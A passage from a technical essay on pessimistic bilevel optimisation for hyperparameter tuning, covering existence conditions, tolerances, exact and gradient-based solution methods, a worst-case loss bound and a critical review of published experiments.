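This score falls towards $p$ as $\lambda$ shrinks, but at $\lambda=0$ the whole segment of solutions returns and the score jumps to $4p$. Every positive $\lambda$ is worse than some smaller positive one, and zero is worse than all the small positive ones, so the pessimistic search has no solution. The optimistic search does have one, since $\varphi_o(0)=0$. Stein and Zemkoho note that problems with an optimistic solution but no pessimistic one are easy to find.

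The pessimistic score in the ridge example is not lower semicontinuous. A function is lower semicontinuous if its value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values along any sequence approaching that point. Such a function attains its minimum on any closed and bounded set, so lower semicontinuity is enough to guarantee a best $\lambda$ there. The score is lower semicontinuous if $S$ is inner semicontinuous, meaning that every solution at $\lambda$ is the limit of solutions at nearby values. The ridge penalty violates this condition at $\lambda=0$, because $(0,1)$ is a solution there but all the solutions at small positive $\lambda$ are near $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The cap satisfies it, because a small change in the cap changes the segment's length only slightly.

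Small errors in training can also have large effects on the chosen $\lambda$. Suppose training under the ridge penalty may stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Moving the weights by $t\,(-1,1)$ from the solution adds only $2\lambda t^2$ to the penalised loss, so $t$ can be as large as $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(2\lambda)}$. When $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\lambda$, the worst score is approximately

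$$p\,\Big(1+\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}\Big)^2+(1-p)\Big(\frac{\lambda}{2+\lambda}\Big)^2 .$$

With $p=0.1$ and perfect training, the best $\lambda$ is as close to zero as possible. With a training error of $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, it is about 0.04. For small errors, the best $\lambda$ grows as the fifth root of $\varepsilon$, so making $\varepsilon$ 100,000 times smaller makes the best $\lambda$ only ten times smaller. The score at the best $\lambda$ rises only from 0.100 to 0.102. But an engineer who assumed perfect training and set $\lambda=10^{-6}$ could get the model $(0,1)$, whose validation loss is 0.4.

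### Adding a tolerance

A natural response is to take the maximum over the near-optimal set instead of $S(\lambda)$. Apaydin Ustun and colleagues give three reasons for doing so. Training may not reach the minimum, a wider set of models gives some margin if the test data differ from the training data, and comparing several tolerances shows how sensitive the hyperparameters are even when the solution is unique. The lowest pessimistic score never falls as the tolerance grows, since the maximum runs over more models. There is no general rule for setting the tolerance, because the right value depends on a shift that the engineer doesn't know.

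The way of measuring the tolerance makes a big difference. With an absolute tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal set in the capped example contains all weights with $(w_1+w_2-1)^2\le\varepsilon$ and $0\le w_2\le\lambda$. The worst of them has $w_2=\lambda$ and $w_1+w_2=1-\sqrt\varepsilon$, which gives the score

$$4p\lambda^2+4p\lambda\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\varepsilon .$$

For $p=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.45 instead of 0.4. The best cap is still zero, where the score is $\varepsilon$.

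With the relative tolerance of Apaydin Ustun and colleagues, the limit is $(1+\varepsilon)\times0=0$, so the set does not grow. The score in the capped example remains $4p\lambda^2$ even if $\varepsilon=100$. The tolerance also has no effect for any other network that reaches exactly zero loss on its training examples.

The relative tolerance also fails in a case where a tolerance would be useful. With the slightly noisy copy of the first feature described earlier, $(1,0)$ is the only solution and the pessimistic score is zero for every cap. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 readmits $(0,1)$ when the cap is 1, and the score rises back to about $4p$. A relative tolerance has no effect because the minimum loss is still zero. If the labels also had noise of variance 0.1, the minimum loss would be 0.1, and a relative tolerance of 10% would admit the same models as the absolute one.

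### An exact route for linear classifiers

To turn the pessimistic problem into something a standard solver can handle, Apaydin Ustun and colleagues start from a reformulation by Bo Zeng (2020), one of their number. The difficulty is that the condition $w\in S(\lambda)$ refers to the minimum training loss, which is itself the answer to an optimisation problem. Zeng introduces a second copy of the weights, $\bar w$, and gives the outer problem control of it:

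$$\min_{\lambda,\,\bar w}\;\max_{w}\;\big\{L_V(w)\;:\;L_{\text{train}}(w,\lambda)\le L_{\text{train}}(\bar w,\lambda)\big\}.$$

For any choice of $\bar w$, the models that satisfy the constraint include all of $S(\lambda)$, so the maximum is never below the pessimistic score. If $\bar w$ is in $S(\lambda)$, only the models in $S(\lambda)$ satisfy the constraint, and the maximum equals the pessimistic score. Minimising over $\bar w$ therefore gives the pessimistic score without knowing the minimum training loss in advance. In the capped example, a copy with training loss $\varepsilon$ gives the score given above, $4p\lambda^2+4p\lambda\sqrt\varepsilon+\varepsilon$, which is lowest when $\varepsilon=0$.

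The problem now has two levels, and the inner one is still hard to solve because the usual losses are convex in the weights of a linear model, and a convex function can have many separate local maxima. For classification with labels $\pm1$, reversing the validation labels avoids this difficulty. A classifier that gets 3 of 10 validation labels wrong gets the other 7 wrong when all the labels are reversed, so the classifier with the most errors on the true labels has the fewest on the reversed labels. The search for the worst model therefore becomes an ordinary training problem on the reversed validation labels, subject to the constraint on the training loss.

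This step is exact only for the 0–1 loss, which is hard to minimise, so Apaydin Ustun and colleagues use the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, instead. Predictions with $yf(x)=-1$ and $yf(x)=-3$ have hinge losses of 2 and 4 on the true label, but both have zero loss on the reversed label. Minimising the reversed loss therefore does not favour the second, worse prediction. To reduce this mismatch, they propose reversing only the labels of points that the optimistic classifier gets wrong or places inside its margin. In their small-sample experiments on breast cancer data, however, they reversed all the labels.

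With the hinge loss and a linear classifier, the inner problem is a linear program. Its solutions are exactly the points that satisfy a list of optimality conditions, so the conditions can replace the inner problem. Many of these conditions have the form $ab=0$ with $a,b\ge0$, so at least one of the two quantities must be zero. A binary variable $z$ selects which one through the constraints $a\le Mz$ and $b\le M(1-z)$, where $M$ is a large constant. A commercial solver can then find the global optimum of the resulting mixed-integer program. Masiha and colleagues warn that such methods are sensitive to $M$, because too small a value excludes valid solutions and too large a value causes numerical trouble.

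The number of binary variables grows with the number of training examples, reversed validation labels and features. Apaydin Ustun and colleagues tested one case with 50 training examples, 50 validation examples and 100 features, which requires up to about 400 binary variables. The features came from a neural network with fixed weights, and the program optimised only the linear classifier on top. Solving such a program for all the weights of a large network is infeasible.

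The global optimum of this program is not always the true pessimistic optimum. The model it finds may not be the worst one, so its validation loss may understate the pessimistic score. The final program is also still partly optimistic because it minimises over all its variables, including $w$. When several models tie on the reversed labels, it uses the one with the lowest validation loss. Such ties are harmless with the 0–1 loss because the tied models make equally many errors on the true labels, but with the hinge loss their true losses can differ.

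Apaydin Ustun and colleagues checked their solutions by computing the worst-case loss of the optimistic hyperparameters, which should never be lower than that of the pessimistic ones. It was consistently higher. This check is reassuring but limited, because they computed both losses with label reversal.

Stein and Zemkoho avoid the binary variables with duality. A concave maximisation problem with suitable constraints has the same value as its dual, which is a minimisation problem. Replacing the maximum over $w$ with its dual turns the minimum of a maximum into a single minimisation. If the inner objective and all constraints are linear and the outer objective is quadratic and concave in the inner variables, the result is a quadratic program with linear constraints. Optimistic problems have no comparable reformulation, and Stein and Zemkoho suggest that pessimistic problems need not be harder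 than optimistic ones.

In preliminary tests, the reformulation outperformed existing methods. However, the standard second-order test for a local minimum fails at every candidate point, which makes solutions harder to check. For hyperparameter tuning, the bigger obstacle is the need for concavity. Squared loss and hinge loss are convex in the weights of a linear model, so the dual would not in general equal the worst validation loss.

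### Smoothing the worst case

Gradient methods scale better than mixed-integer programs, but $\varphi_p$ usually has kinks where the worst model changes. Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, approximate it with a smooth function. They start from the same two copies of the weights as Zeng and replace the constraint with a penalty of strength $\rho$. The version that Cao and colleagues published in 2026 uses the function

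$$L_V(w)-\rho\big(L_{\text{train}}(w,\lambda)-L_{\text{train}}(\bar w,\lambda)\big)+\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\|\bar w\|^2-\sigma\langle w,\bar w\rangle-\tfrac{\sigma'}{2}\|w\|^2 ,$$

which they maximise over $w$ and minimise over $\bar w$. The first copy, $w$, raises the validation loss but pays for any training loss above that of $\bar w$. The terms with $\sigma$ pull $\bar w$ towards $w$, and together with the last term they ensure that the optimal pair is unique. The optimal value is then a differentiable function of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ affects the validation loss only through the weights, its gradient is

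$$\rho\,\big(\nabla_\lambda L_{\text{train}}(\bar w,\lambda)-\nabla_\lambda L_{\text{train}}(w,\lambda)\big).$$

A step against this gradient raises the training loss of the bad model $w$ relative to that of $\bar w$, which tends to remove $w$ from the solution set.

Finding the optimal pair exactly at every step would be slow, so the algorithm, called SiPBA, only tracks it. Each round has three steps:

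1. Move $w$ one gradient step up and $\bar w$ one gradient step down.
2. Use the new pair to estimate the gradient with respect to $\lambda$, and move $\lambda$ one step against it.
3. Increase $\rho$ slightly and reduce $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$.

No round requires second derivatives or a full inner training run. The allowed range of the weights can't depend on $\lambda$, so in the two-feature example $\lambda$ would have to appear in the loss instead of in the cap, for instance by writing $w_2=\lambda u$ with $0\le u\le1$.

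If $\varphi_p$ is lower semicontinuous and each smoothed problem is solved to its global minimum, any limit of these minima as $\rho$ grows and the other parameters shrink is a true pessimistic solution. The algorithm itself is guaranteed only to approach points where the gradient of the smoothed problem vanishes. Over $K$ rounds, the smallest squared gradient measure falls as $K^{-(1-s-2t)}$, where $\lambda$'s step size shrinks as $k^{-s}$ and $\rho$ grows as $k^t$. A version that estimates gradients from random samples converges more slowly, at best at a rate close to $K^{-1/2}$.

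The exponents must satisfy $s>7t$ and $s+2t<1$, which together imply $t<\tfrac19$, so a million rounds multiply $\rho$ by less than five. With settings that give a fast rate, $\rho$ grows even more slowly. For example, $t=0.01$ and $s=0.08$ give a rate of $K^{-0.9}$, but a million rounds raise $\rho$ by only 15%. The algorithm then quickly solves a smoothed problem that approaches the pessimistic one very slowly, and the result depends heavily on the initial value of $\rho$.

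Cao and colleagues prove that, under further conditions including inner semicontinuity of $S$, some subsequence of the hyperparameters converges to a C-stationary point of the original problem. Local solutions are C-stationary under suitable assumptions, but other points can be too.

The most restrictive assumptions are that the training loss is convex in the weights and the validation loss is concave in them. The 2025 version required strong concavity, which the $\sigma'$ term made unnecessary. In the capped example, the validation loss along the solution set is $4pw_2^2$, which is convex. Its gradient is zero at the best model, $w_2=0$, so gradient ascent can stall there, far from the worst model. The 2025 paper includes regression experiments with squared validation loss, which also fall outside its theorems.

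On a synthetic problem with 100 variables that meets the concavity condition, Cao and colleagues' method reached a relative error below $10^{-4}$ from all ten starting points, in about one second on average. An earlier gradient method, which uses second derivatives and nested loops, also succeeded from every start but took 87 seconds. Two methods based on relaxed optimality conditions succeeded only once in ten runs.

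### Sampling the solution set

Masiha and colleagues don't require either loss to be convex or concave. They draw models at random from the neighbourhood of the solution set and average the worst of them. The models come from the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-L_{\text{train}}(w,\lambda)/\tau)$. As the temperature $\tau$ goes to zero, almost all the probability settles on $S(\lambda)$. A simple way to sample from it is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise:

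$$w\;\leftarrow\; w-h\,\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\lambda)+\sqrt{2\tau h}\;\xi ,$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is a fresh standard normal vector.

The highest loss in a random sample is an unstable number, so they use the superquantile instead: the mean validation loss of the worst share $\delta$ of models. It is also the solution of a simple one-dimensional problem,

$$\min_{\beta}\;\Big\{\beta+\tfrac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L_V(w)-\beta,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

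which is convex in $\beta$. In the capped example, the Gibbs distribution spreads $w_2$ evenly between 0 and $\lambda$. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the mean of $4pw_2^2$ over the worst share becomes

$$4p\lambda^2\Big(1-\delta+\frac{\delta^2}{3}\Big).$$

With $\delta=0.1$ this is about 90% of the pessimistic score, and it still picks $\lambda=0$.

In general, the approximation error is at most of order $\delta^{1/k}+\sqrt\tau/\delta$, where $k$ is the dimension of the solution set. The first term comes from averaging over the worst share $\delta$ of models instead of taking the maximum, and the second from sampling at a positive temperature $\tau$. To get an error of order $a$, Masiha and colleagues set $\delta=a^k$ and $\tau=a^{2(k+1)}$. For $a=0.1$, $\delta$ is 0.1 when the solution set is one-dimensional but $10^{-10}$ when it is ten-dimensional, so only one sampled model in ten billion falls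 in the worst share.

The outer search estimates slopes from approximate scores rather than computing gradients. It picks random directions and, along each one, compares the scores at two points a distance $r$ on either side of the current $\lambda$. The theorem guarantees that the returned $\lambda$ is close to stationary in a weak sense, on average over the algorithm's randomness. This means that some weighted average of the slopes of $\varphi_p$ within distance $r$ of $\lambda$, adjusted for any limits on $\lambda$, has a size of order $a$.

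The price is enormous. With $m$ hyperparameters, the bound on the number of training-loss gradients grows as

$$m^{15+12k}\,a^{-2}\,(a\,r)^{-12k-14}.$$

Even for $k=1$, halving $a$ multiplies the bound by $2^{28}$, or about 270 million. A loose analysis may account for part of this increase, but not all of it. Masiha and colleagues point out that finding the maximum of a general smooth function over a $k$-dimensional sphere to accuracy $a$ takes on the order of $a^{-k}$ evaluations in the worst case. In the earlier example of a linear model with more weights than examples, $k$ was at least 500.

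The theorem's conditions on the training loss differ from those for SiPBA but are also strict. Near the minima, the gap between the loss and its minimum value must be at most a constant times the squared gradient norm, so that training can't stall there. Every other point with zero gradient must be a strict local maximum, so the loss can't have saddle points, which are common in neural networks. Far from the minima, the loss must grow at least quadratically. Under these conditions, the solution set and the pessimistic score change continuously with $\lambda$, so a best $\lambda$ exists on any closed and bounded range. The solution set must also be a connected, bounded surface without edges, such as a circle or a sphere. The segment in the capped example has end points, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although the approximation works there.

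In practice, the method can do much better than its bound. Masiha and colleagues tested the pessimistic version on a toy problem whose solution set is a sphere and whose single hyperparameter starts at distance 1 from its best value. After 500 outer steps, the average remaining distance was 0.011 for a four-dimensional sphere and 0.045 for a 29-dimensional one.

An engineer could also keep $\delta$ at about 10% and treat the superquantile as the target. This takes much less computation, but the score then depends on how the Gibbs distribution weights the models. At low temperature, the distribution gives more weight to solutions around which the training loss rises slowly. A bad model in a narrow valley may therefore hardly affect the score, even though it would have its full effect on $\varphi_p$.

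## What pessimistic selection guarantees, and how it has performed

A pessimistic score takes a lot of compute to calculate, but a low score gives an upper limit on the loss of the models that will end up in use. Deriving this limit takes three steps.

### An upper limit on the loss

First, whichever exact solution training returns at the chosen $\lambda$, its validation loss is by definition at most $\hat\varphi_p(\lambda)$, the highest validation loss of any member of $S(\lambda)$. The hat marks a value computed on a finite sample of $n$ validation points. If training stops slightly short of the minimum, the same bound holds with the near-optimal set in place of $S(\lambda)$, provided the set's tolerance is at least as large as the shortfall. If the model can fit every training example, the minimum training loss is zero, so the shortfall equals the training loss.

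The second step goes from the sample to the distribution $V$. Suppose that the $n$ points are independent draws from $V$, that training never uses them, that the engineer listed the $N$ candidate settings of $\lambda$ before seeing the points, and that losses lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss of a fixed model on the $n$ points is more than $t$ below the model's expected loss with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$.

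Apply this to the model $w^*_\lambda$ in $S(\lambda)$ with the highest expected loss on $V$. Nobody needs to know which model this is. It depends on the training data and on $V$ but not on the $n$ points, so the inequality covers it. Across $N$ settings, the probability of any such failure is at most $Ne^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives $t=\sqrt{\ln(N/\delta)/(2n)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every listed $\lambda$ and every $w$ in $S(\lambda)$ then satisfy

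$$L_V(w)\;\le\;L_V(w^*_\lambda)\;\le\;\hat L_V(w^*_\lambda)+t\;\le\;\hat\varphi_p(\lambda)+t .$$

With $N=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, $t$ is 0.62 for 10 validation points and 0.06 for 1,000. The number of settings matters much less, because it enters through a logarithm. With 1,000 points, going from 100 settings to a billion (nine caps with ten possible values each) raises $t$ only from 0.06 to 0.11.

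The third step adds the total variation distance between $V$ and $Q$, since a change of distribution can't raise the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1 by more than that:

$$L_Q(w)\;\le\;\hat\varphi_p(\lambda)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}+\mathrm{TV}(V,Q)\qquad\text{for every } w\in S(\lambda).$$

The engineer can calculate the first two terms, but the last requires knowledge of $Q$.

In the capped two-feature example, let $x_1=\pm1$, so that every solution's squared errors lie between 0 and 4 and the distance is multiplied by 4. The features are opposite in a tenth of the validation inputs and all the test inputs, so the distance is 0.9 and adds 3.6 to the limit. Ignoring sampling error, the limit for a cap of 1 is $0.4+3.6=4$, which equals the shifted error of $(0,1)$. For a cap of 0 the limit is still 3.6, although the only solution, $(1,0)$, has no shifted error. This is because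 the distance term is the same for every model, including safe ones.

A bounded density ratio gives a better limit here. Test-like inputs make up a tenth of $V$, so no model's expected loss on $Q$ can be more than ten times its expected loss on $V$. The limit becomes $10\times4p\lambda^2=4\lambda^2$, which is exact for every cap. However, any sampling error is also multiplied by ten.

### When the model already exists

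The second and third steps work without the maximum. If the engineer has trained one model $w_\lambda$ per setting, without the validation data, the same argument gives

$$L_Q(w_\lambda)\;\le\;\hat L_V(w_\lambda)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}+\mathrm{TV}(V,Q).$$

This limit is never higher than the pessimistic one, because $w_\lambda$ is in $S(\lambda)$. With a cap of 1 and $p=0.1$, gradient descent from zero finds a model with a validation loss of 0.1, whereas the pessimistic score is 0.4. The higher score doesn't help an engineer who will deploy exactly that model.

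The maximum is worth using when the deployed model will be a member of $S(\lambda)$ other than the one validated. For example, a company may retrain with a new seed after every software update, or publish its training data and settings for hospitals to run themselves. The pessimistic limit applies to all these models before anyone trains them. An ordinary validation score applies only to the weights it was measured on and can be a very poor guide to other models, as in the collapse on retraining after a warm start.

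The limit no longer applies if the training data changes, because $S(\lambda)$ changes too. Engineers often add the validation data to the training data after choosing $\lambda$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Training several models per setting is a precaution that takes less computation. If an engineer fixes $\lambda$ and trains 19 models with independent seeds, the chance that a twentieth has a higher validation loss than all of them is at most 1 in 20, because each of the 20 is equally likely to be the worst. This bound applies only to further runs of the same procedure, while the pessimistic limit applies to any procedure that ends in $S(\lambda)$.

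### When the worst case can't choose, or chooses badly

If the validation data resemble the training data, as in the case $p=0$ of the two-feature example, every cap gets the same score even though the worst shifted error is $4\lambda^2$. Allowing an absolute tolerance $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because every cap then scores $\varepsilon$.

If $p$ is small but positive, the engineer can still end up in the same position by chance. When one input in a thousand has opposite features, a sample of 1,000 validation points has a 0.37 probability of containing none. In this noise-free example, a single such point would be enough to select $\lambda=0$, because the worst validation loss would then be $4\lambda^2/n$, which is lowest at $\lambda=0$.

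Very flexible models produce a tie at the other extreme. A large network can usually fit any labelling of its data. Unless $\lambda$ restricts it, $S(\lambda)$ then contains a network that is right on every training example and wrong on every validation example, so every $\lambda$ gets the worst possible score. Small linear models have the same problem when data are scarce enough. A linear classifier with nine features and an intercept can fit any labelling of almost any ten points. With five training examples, five validation examples and no limits on the weights, some classifier gets all the training examples right and all the validation examples wrong.

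Pessimistic selection can also choose a setting whose solutions are all equally mediocre. In the earlier ridge example with $p=0.1$, a tiny penalty scores about 0.1 and no penalty scores 0.4, so pessimistic selection picks the penalty and gets a model close to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Its shifted error is 1, no better than always predicting zero. Without the penalty, a training procedure that favours the first feature would produce $(1,0)$, which has no error. Pessimistic selection would still pick the penalty even if training without it produced $(1,0)$ in 99 runs out of 100.

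### Two small medical datasets

Apaydin Ustun and colleagues ran the most direct test of pessimistic selection, tuning linear classifiers with a separate cap on each weight. One dataset described 449 breast tumours using nine features, and the other described 768 people, some with diabetes, using eight. They held out half of each dataset for testing and drew the training and validation examples from the other half. There was no distribution shift, so any benefit had to come from handling small samples better.

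The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent over ten random splits, with ten validation examples.

| Training examples | Breast cancer, pessimistic | Breast cancer, optimistic | Diabetes, pessimistic | Diabetes, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.5 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| 10 | 90.1 | 76.3 | 71.7 | 70.4 |
| 15 | 90.6 | 87.0 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| 20 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 73.7 | 73.9 |

On breast cancer, the pessimistic method beat the optimistic one in all 16 combinations of training and validation size that Apaydin Ustun and colleagues report. On diabetes, it was far ahead with five training examples. In the other 12 diabetes combinations, the optimistic method won five and tied two, and the pessimistic method was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. Once there were more than about 50 training and validation examples in total, the two methods gave the same results on both datasets. The researchers'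 explanation is that the training problem then has only one solution.

The largest gains therefore come where the guarantee is too loose to be useful. With ten validation points and 100 settings, it adds 0.62 to an error rate, so only the experiments support pessimistic selection at this scale.

The results depend heavily on which weights Apaydin Ustun and colleagues tested, because a choice of hyperparameters leaves many possible models. For the tests on shifted data described below, they scored the optimistic hyperparameters at their worst near-optimal weights, which they found by label reversal. For the small-sample test, they refer to "evaluated" optimistic models, which suggests they used the same procedure. The low accuracies also suggest this, since 55% is strikingly low for an easy dataset like breast cancer, and 54% on diabetes is below the about 65% that a classifier would get by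 always answering "no diabetes".

They never state outright which weights they tested for the pessimistic formulation. Their phrase "derived models by pessimistic formulation" suggests they tested the weights that their final program returns. These weights approximate the worst model under the hyperparameters the program chose.

If that reading is right, the experiment compares the worst case under each selection method, which is a sensible test because pessimistic selection tries to minimise the worst case. It doesn't show how an ordinary training run would have done with the optimistic hyperparameters, and that could have been much better than 55%. It also doesn't compare pessimistic selection with the usual practice of training one model per setting and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss.

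The two sides also search for their worst models differently, which may make the pessimistic side look better than it is. Label reversal may miss the true worst case on either side, but the pessimistic program breaks ties in favour of the lowest validation loss, while the search for the rival's weights does not.

### Perturbed test data

To test the effect of shift, Apaydin Ustun and colleagues moved some of the test points up to a distance $\rho$ in directions an attacker would choose. The features had variance 1, and $\rho$ went up to 0.6. They kept the validation data clean in one version and perturbed it with $\rho=0.3$ in the other. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over five runs with a relative tolerance of 20%, with the pessimistic result before the optimistic one.

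| Validation data | Test perturbation $\rho$ | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 93.8 / 93.0 | 72.7 / 72.3 |
| Clean | 0.3 | 92.9 / 91.1 | 68.7 / 68.2 |
| Clean | 0.6 | 91.1 / 89.5 | 62.9 / 63.3 |
| Perturbed | 0 | 94.5 / 93.3 | 71.3 / 68.3 |
| Perturbed | 0.3 | 93.5 / 92.1 | 67.3 / 65.7 |
| Perturbed | 0.6 | 92.6 / 89.2 | 63.3 / 62.7 |

With clean validation data, pessimistic selection was clearly better on breast cancer only for tolerances up to 40%, and on diabetes only when the perturbation was also at most 0.2. Apaydin Ustun and colleagues suggest that a large tolerance obscures the signal from the training data. With perturbed validation data, the advantage was more consistent, and at a tolerance of 20% it held at all seven perturbation strengths on both datasets. The guarantee gives a reason to expect this, since perturbing the validation data brings $V$ closer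 to $Q$.

The diabetes results fit that explanation less well. For test data with $\rho=0.3$, perturbing the validation data to match should have helped, but pessimistic accuracy fell from 68.7% with clean validation data to 67.3% with perturbed data. Optimistic accuracy fell further, from 68.2% to 65.7%, which widened the gap between the methods. With five runs and standard deviations that often reach two to four points on this dataset, none of these differences is reliable.

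The choice of points to perturb is a bigger concern. Apaydin Ustun and colleagues took the perturbation directions from a separate classifier, but they perturbed only test points inside the optimistic classifier's margin, the band around its boundary where it is least certain. A shift aimed at one model can leave another that fits equally well unharmed, as the earlier example with random-features networks showed. Perturbing every test point, or the points inside each classifier's own margin, would have been a fairer test.

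### An image transfer test

The gap was larger on images. Apaydin Ustun and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits, removed its last layer and used the 100 outputs of the remaining network as features. They tuned a linear classifier on 50 training and 50 validation images of the digits 1 and 7, then tested it on FashionMNIST. Over five runs, the pessimistic models averaged 97% accuracy, while the optimistic ones, again measured at their worst near-optimal weights, averaged about 86%.

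It is hard to tell what shift this measures. FashionMNIST consists of pictures of clothing, yet Apaydin Ustun and colleagues describe its images as having "true digit labels" and report that the original digit network scores 87.5% on it without any change. A network trained only on digits should score close to chance on ten kinds of clothing, so either the test images were something else or the procedure differed from the description. The 11-point gap is evidence that the worst model under optimistic hyperparameters can be much worse on some shifted data, but I wouldn't generalise from it to other image shifts.

 

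### Exact pessimistic training in decision problems

Decision-focused learning has more results, though its ties are between decisions, not trained weights. Jiménez, Pagnoncelli and Yaman (2025), in *Pessimistic bilevel optimization approach for decision-focused learning*, studied the knapsack problem, in which a planner packs the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. A linear model predicts the items' values from five features. Their method directly minimises pessimistic regret, which is the share of the achievable value that the planner loses when it takes the worst of the packings that tie on predicted value.

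They compared it with ordinary regression and with SPO+, an established loss function that replaces pessimistic regret with a convex upper bound. For small problems, they also ran a stronger version of SPO+ that needs more computation and uses an exact description of all feasible packings.

On the training data, the direct method had the lowest regret, or tied for it, in all 18 cases with ten items. On new data it tied for the lowest regret in six cases, and another method did better in the other 12. In one case with 100 training examples, its regret rose from 0.22% in training to 1.96% on new data, where the three other methods all had about 0.72%. This is overfitting, and it decreased as the number of examples grew.

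Jiménez and colleagues then spread the training examples more evenly over the range of the features and added a penalty on large weights to their own method. It now had the lowest regret on new data in 10 of the 18 cases, including five ties. Its ranking improved because the other methods' regret rose more. Its own average regret rose from 1.07% to 1.18%, while that of regression rose from 1.11% to 1.46%. In further experiments, the method did best when the true relation between features and values was far from linear, which a linear model can't capture.

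*Decision-focused predictions via pessimistic bilevel optimization*, by Bucarey, Calderón and colleagues, reports a similar gap between training and test results. Its method starts from the SPO+ solution and reduces the pessimistic regret, first with a local search and then by alternating between two linear programs. On 18 small shortest-path problems, this lowered training regret every time, by 11% to 82%, but it lowered test regret in nine cases and raised it in eight.

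Neither study includes optimistic selection, and SPO+ approximates the pessimistic objective. The studies therefore test how much it helps to solve the pessimistic problem more exactly. With a few hundred examples or fewer, a more exact solution often fits the training data better without making better decisions on new data.

In Bucarey and colleagues' two-item example, the useless zero predictor described earlier has an optimistic regret of 0 but a pessimistic regret of 3.5. Ordinary regression has a pessimistic regret of 0.5, and the best predictor has one of 0.25.

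### Later comparisons with neural networks and spam filters

Cao and colleagues (2025) tested their gradient method, SiPBA, on networks whose early layers are the outer variables and whose final linear layer is the inner solution. On handwritten digits and on clothing images, the pessimistic version had the highest average test accuracy over ten runs. The optimistic methods used different training algorithms, so the result doesn't separate the effect of pessimism from that of the optimiser. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment didn't test performance under distribution shift.

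The training problem may have had few equally good solutions to choose between. With 50,000 training images and fewer than 100 inputs to the final layer of this small network, squared loss normally has a single best solution. The optimistic and pessimistic problems are then the same.

Their spam experiment involves a real shift, because they train a filter on one collection of emails and test it on four, three of them new. The outer variables are the filter's weights, and the inner problem is a spammer rewriting emails to get past the filter. Pessimism means assuming that when several rewrites suit the spammer equally well, the spammer chooses the one that harms the filter most. SiPBA raised average accuracy over the four collections by 3.6 to 20.1 points compared with ordinary training under the same loss function.

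Most of this gain may come from anticipating the spammer rather than from pessimism. Cao and colleagues also ran an older version of the model in which the spammer always has a unique best rewrite, so pessimism makes no difference. With cross-entropy loss, both versions beat ordinary training by an average of 13.5 points. With hinge loss, the older version gained 4.5 points and SiPBA gained 9.0. Pessimism may explain some of that difference, but the two versions also differ in solver and settings.

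In the 2026 extension, Cao and colleagues report that the pessimistic method has advantages over its optimistic counterpart on spam classification and on problems where predictions feed into decisions. They also describe pessimistic bilevel optimisation as much less explored than the optimistic kind.

### Published doubts

Vicol and colleagues question whether either kind of selection is useful for tuning. They describe the two kinds as choosing hyperparameters for which training reaches the minimum or maximum performance on the validation set, and write that "it is unclear why this would be beneficial". Nobody would want hyperparameters that maximise the validation loss, but their formal definition of pessimistic selection chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the worst loss. This is useful because it limits in advance how high the loss can be for models that nobody has trained yet.

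Their illustration raises a more serious problem. It shows a dataset compressed into two synthetic points, and a flexible classifier that labels both points correctly but misclassifies the original data. If such a classifier exists wherever the two points lie, the pessimistic score is equally bad for every placement and can't be used to choose between them. Pessimistic selection needs hyperparameters that shrink the solution set, such as caps on the weights of a linear model.

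Petrulionyte and colleagues write that, for both the optimistic and pessimistic versions, it is "unclear how well the resulting solutions behave on unseen data". They add that a large inner model requires further optimising the weights for the outer objective, which may cause overfitting.

This objection is strongest against optimistic selection. Choosing the member of $S(\lambda)$ with the lowest validation loss is effectively training on the validation data, and a sufficiently flexible network can bring that loss to zero under any $\lambda$. The pessimistic score takes the maximum over a set that includes the model with the highest expected loss, so it can overstate the risk but, apart from the sampling term $t$, can't understate it. It can still lead to a poor choice of $\lambda$ when there is little validation data, as the knapsack results suggest for the related problem of choosing a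 predictor.

Petrulionyte and colleagues instead propose a search over functions, which requires a bounded density ratio between the outer and inner data. In the two-feature example, validation inputs with opposite features violate that assumption, but without those inputs a pessimistic score can't distinguish between caps.

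## Training for the worst test distribution

The limit that pessimistic selection puts on shifted error includes the distance between $V$ and $Q$, and no choice of $\lambda$ can reduce that term. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) brings the shift into training instead. For a set $\mathcal U$ of possible test distributions, it solves

$$\min_w\;\max_{D\in\mathcal U}\;L_D(w),$$

where $L_D(w)$ is the expected loss of weights $w$ on distribution $D$. If the solution's worst-case loss is $c$, its loss is at most $c$ on every distribution in $\mathcal U$. There is no guarantee for distributions outside $\mathcal U$.

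### Neighbourhoods of the training distribution

One common choice of $\mathcal U$ is every distribution whose KL divergence from $P$ is at most some radius $\rho$. Such a distribution can't contain inputs that never occur under $P$, so it amounts to a reweighting of $P$. Let $r(x,y)$ be its density divided by that of $P$. The worst-case loss is then

$$\max_{r\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[r(x,y)\,\ell(w;x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[r]=1,\;\;\mathbb{E}_P[r\ln r]\le\rho ,$$

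where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The worst reweighting puts extra weight on the examples with the highest loss. In the two-feature example, every reweighting of $P$ still has equal features, so the test distribution is outside the set however large $\rho$ is.

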